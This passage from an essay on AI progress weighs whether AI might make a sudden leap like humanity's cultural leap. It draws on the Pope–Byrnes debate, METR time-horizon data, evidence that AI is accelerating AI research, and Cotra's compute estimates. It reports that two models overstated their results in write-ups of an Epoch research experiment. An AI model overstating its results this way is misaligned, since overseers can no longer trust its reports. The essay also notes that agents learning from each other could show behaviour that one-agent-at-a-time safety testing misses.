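Pope's account also doesn't explain why only humans began to accumulate knowledge through culture. Chimpanzees learn from one another how to crack nuts with stones, but they have never built on that knowledge as people have. Some fairly small change in human brains must have helped, so a modified version of Soares's argument could still hold, in which a modest improvement in an AI lets it begin accumulating knowledge by itself.

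Byrnes (2025), in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, suggests this improvement might be the ability to pick out good ideas and keep building on them. Scientific progress requires this as well as producing and sharing ideas, and in his view Pope explains only the sharing. Mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper would come out knowing more mathematics, because they can judge whether an idea makes sense without new data. An AI can learn in a similar way where a program can check its work, as in chess or formal proofs. No such program exists for law, military strategy or running a business.

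An AI that could do all of this in any field might go far beyond existing human knowledge. People are still discovering things and changing their world, so Byrnes doesn't regard the human leap as a single release of stored-up learning. He expects the change in AI to happen more gradually than in a single training run, perhaps over a couple of years. In January 2025, he thought public models mainly lacked a way to make their corrections last.

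Pope accepts that AI progress could become very fast by other routes. AI systems could do AI research, with each improved system helping to build a better one, and progress could accelerate sharply around the time they start contributing more than people do. They could also gather their own training data, for example by running biology experiments. He expects either process to be less abrupt than the rise of culture and thinks developers could study it as it happens. He also expects the need for new experimental data to limit what an AI can learn. Byrnes answers that some scientists learn far more than others from the same number of measurements because they have better ideas about what to measure.

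A reader of Pope's essay suggested that long written reasoning might make the comparison with evolution apt again, since a model can take thousands of steps before a single update to its weights. Another reader replied that training can act on the reasoning itself, while evolution has no access to an animal's thoughts. The model also keeps its weights when the reasoning ends. This reply seems right to me in substance, but it concerns how learning is stored and does not rule out rapid progress.

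### Copies that pool what they learn

Digital networks can also pass on what they learn in a way no animal can. In talks and interviews since 2023, Geoffrey Hinton has stressed that identical copies of a network can learn from different data and then share their weight changes, so each copy gains what all of them learned.

The two-weight model shows why the copies have to be identical. Given an input of 2, it predicted 3 instead of the correct 5, and one update raised its weights by 0.12 and 0.02. Suppose it sends those two changes to other networks that never saw the example.

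| Network receiving the changes | Weights before | Prediction before | Weights after | Prediction after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical copy | 0.5 and 3 | 3 | 0.62 and 3.02 | 3.74 |
| Network with both signs reversed | −0.5 and −3 | 3 | −0.38 and −2.98 | 2.26 |

Both networks began with the same predictions for every input, but the changes helped only the identical copy. Two people are like the mismatched pair. Even if they know the same things, their brains store them in different connections, so a list of one person's synaptic changes would be useless to the other, and they have to use words instead. Hinton estimates that a sentence carries about 100 bits. One update to a model with 32 billion weights, at 16 bits each, is about 500 billion bits, although much of that is redundant.

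Developers already depend on this sharing. They divide each training batch among many copies of the model, average the slopes and apply the same update to every copy. One K2-Horizon batch holds about 15 million words, which would take a child at least 15 months to hear. Sharing helps explain how a model can learn from more text than anyone could read in thousands of lifetimes. But ordinary training already includes it, so it is no reason to expect a sudden leap. The larger change would come if copies kept learning while in use and continuously pooled what they learned.

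Agents can also influence each other through text. In the attack on Hugging Face, for example, some agents ran experiments for the whole group. This resembles human culture because what one agent learns can reach others without changing what they inherit.

Pope expects safety training to mostly keep working when AI abilities increase suddenly. But developers who test one agent at a time could miss behaviour that appears only when agents learn from each other.

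### Measured growth in 2026

A leap in AI abilities like the one humans made should show up as a break in measured progress. The best-known measure is the time horizon, as defined in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. A model with a 50% time horizon of two hours should succeed about half the time at tasks that take a skilled person two hours, however long the model takes.

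METR (2026) published two estimates of the trend in January, and *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) added another in November.

| Estimate | Time for the horizon to double | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| January 2026, all models since 2019 | 196.5 days | 3.6-fold |
| January 2026, models since 2023 | 130.8 days | 7-fold |
| November 2026 | About 3.6 months | 10-fold |

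The horizon was about an hour in March 2025. By November 2026 it had reached up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks. That growth is extremely fast, and the doubling time has shortened, but progress has sped up by a factor of about two, not 100,000.

The trend is more reliable than the individual horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalyzed METR's data in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* and found that the doubling time moved by less than 10% under every variation tried. A consistent error in the human times as large as the usual difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3. Multiplying task length by the same factor also doesn't represent the same amount of progress each time. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) found that going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is much easier for models than going from 30-minute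 to 5-hour tasks.

Most of METR's tasks involve software and have answers that a program can check, so they resemble the tasks on which reinforcement learning works best, while ordinary work is messier. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares a projection from benchmark scores with data on work inside OpenAI and Google. For September 2026, the projection gives a horizon of 26.7 hours at 80% reliability. The companies' data give about 12 and 9 minutes, which are 133 and 177 times shorter. The projection is not METR's own measurement, and the companies' tasks differ from METR's, but the gap is so large that it is unsafe to treat 26.7 hours as a general level of ability.

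Models also have trouble with the judgement that Byrnes considers essential. METR asked them to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Hong (2026) of Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models met the standard the organisation expects of its employees.

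In a related experiment, described by Owen and Bye (2026) in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Epoch AI tested whether AI can invent better ways to train AI. It asked models to match a recent training method invented by humans, which they had never seen, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The models ran experiments using thousands of dollars' worth of computing. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both overstated their results in their write-ups. The experiment covered only one invention, and newer models have since appeared, but it suggests that AI was not yet ready to replace researchers in the loop Pope described.

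### When AI speeds up AI research

AI can speed up research long before it can do all of it. In one pilot, METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people spent eight hours making a training program run faster, with help from one of two models assigned at random. Those with the newer model, Fable 5, took about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight hours with Opus 4.6, which made them 1.8 times as fast. The pilot covered only one task, and on a whole project, researchers would also spend time waiting for experiments to finish.

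METR also studied progress at Anthropic. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI [recursive self-improvement] in 2027* (2026) reports that METR concluded abilities there were advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own contribution to research probably caused most of the acceleration. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check how well it supports these conclusions.

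A doubling of speed does not settle whether progress will keep accelerating. Suppose the next doubling of ability takes 12 months and each later one takes 80% as long as the one before. The total time for all future doublings would be

12 ÷ (1 − 0.8) = 60 months

so progress would become explosive within five years unless it ran into some limit. If each doubling took 125% as long instead, progress would keep slowing down, even with AI doing all the research.

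In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) describes a feedback loop in which better models supply more research labour, which adds to the total research effort and so produces better models. The findings from Anthropic made him considerably more confident that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderately more confident that progress would then keep accelerating. Researchers also need computing power for experiments, and a shortage could hold them back even with unlimited AI labour.

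So far, the evidence fits Pope's account better than the prediction that AI will repeat the human leap. Progress is accelerating, probably through the feedback he described, and there is no sign of a sudden release of stored-up learning. But this is weak evidence against Soares, whose prediction concerns an AI much more general than today's. We can't infer from a smooth curve on software tasks what would happen after an AI gained good judgement in every field.

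### One lifetime or all of evolution

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, used biology to forecast when AI might transform the world. She estimated how much computation it would take to train an AI system capable of this, and when someone would be able to afford it. She based two of her estimates of the computation on evolution and on learning over a human lifetime, the processes that people compare with training.

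| | A human lifetime | All of evolution |
|---|---|---|
| What it counts | One brain growing to adulthood | The nervous systems of all animals since neurons first appeared |
| Operations per second | 10¹⁵ | 10²⁵ |
| Seconds | 10⁹ (about 32 years) | 10¹⁶ (hundreds of millions of years) |
| Total operations | 10²⁴ | 10⁴¹ |

The second total is 10¹⁷ times the first. A factor of 10¹⁰ comes from counting every animal alive at a given time, mostly tiny ones such as worms, instead of one human brain. The remaining factor of 10⁷ comes from the longer period.

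The estimates also rest on different assumptions about the work left to do. A child starts with a brain already shaped by evolution, so the lifetime figure makes sense only if engineers have found a learning method about as good as a child's. Cotra adjusted it upwards because engineers might not have found one. The evolution figure allows for a search that must also discover the learning method, about as inefficiently as natural selection did. Cotra gave the lifetime estimate a weight of 5% and the evolution estimate 10%, with most of the rest on figures in between. The resulting median date was around 2050, which Cotra moved to about 2040 in 2022.

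Training runs have since passed the unadjusted lifetime figure. A common rule estimates the computation for pretraining as six operations per weight per token. For K2-Horizon's 32 billion weights and 22 trillion tokens, that gives about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, or four times the lifetime figure. Companies rarely publish figures for their largest models, but the long-term trend suggests about 10²⁷ operations for the largest runs of 2026. That is a thousand times the lifetime figure but only one part in 10¹⁴ of the evolution estimate.

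Models trained with a few lifetimes' worth of computation did not match an adult in every kind of work, so the lifetime figure alone was too low for the methods of the time. The evolution figure was far more than developers needed to give models their current abilities. Neither result shows how much computation would be enough for an AI that can do everything a person can. Eliezer Yudkowsky objected in 2021 that brains and computers use their operations so differently that a total for one is little help in estimating a total for the other. The comparison produced a range that included the scale of today's models, but it covered 17 powers of ten, which is too wide to be much of a guide.

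Cotra's more recent forecasts rely on measured trends instead. In January 2026, the longest measured time horizon was about five hours, and Cotra's median guess for the end of the year was 24 hours. Within weeks, METR estimated about 12 hours for a new model, with a range from 5.3 to 66 hours. In March, Cotra (2026) called the forecast much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. METR's November figure of up to 27 hours was close to the original guess, although the tasks had become harder by then.
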